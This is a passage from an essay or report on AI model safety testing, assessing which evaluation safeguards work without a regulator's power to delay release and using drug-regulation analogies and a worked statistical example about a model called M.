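Several of the safeguards need only a developer's cooperation or a law backed by fines, but others lose most of their effect if nobody can delay a release.

| Safeguard | Without a veto | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what the developer tested | Works | Little, if an outsider can check the hash |
| Fixing the test plan in advance | Mostly works | Pressure to commit to a high minimum effort |
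| Monitoring after release | Mostly works, if fines enforce reporting | A way to force a dangerous model's withdrawal |
| Inspecting the test site | Works if the law guarantees entry | Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can end the visit |
| Reanalysing the raw results | Works if the law guarantees the data | A way for doubts to delay the release |
| Retesting after a change | Works poorly | A reason to wait until the changed model passes |
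| Showing that the test would find the danger | Works poorly | A cost to the developer when its test is too weak |

A positive control is useful even if the developer runs it voluntarily, because it shows readers how sensitive the test was. But readers who find the test too weak can't make the developer run a better one. In drug regulation, an imprecise result counts against the sponsor, as it did for the makers of diabetes drugs under the FDA's old limit on heart risk.

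Customers and courts could also put some pressure on developers. Insurers help drug regulators because they generally won't pay for an unapproved product. Large customers could similarly refuse to buy M until its developer had answered an evaluator's questions. A legal duty of care, as in the Senate draft, would give developers a reason to test well because a court might later examine what they had done. The duty works better for harms like the burglary of a company than for a pandemic, which would cost far more than any developer could pay.

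M failed all 30 tasks, which puts an upper limit of about 9.5 percent on the share of such attacks it can do. If a regulator required a limit below 5 percent, M would have to fail all of 59 tasks, so the developer would have to build and run 29 more before releasing it. Without a regulator, the developer can publish the 9.5 percent limit and release M immediately.
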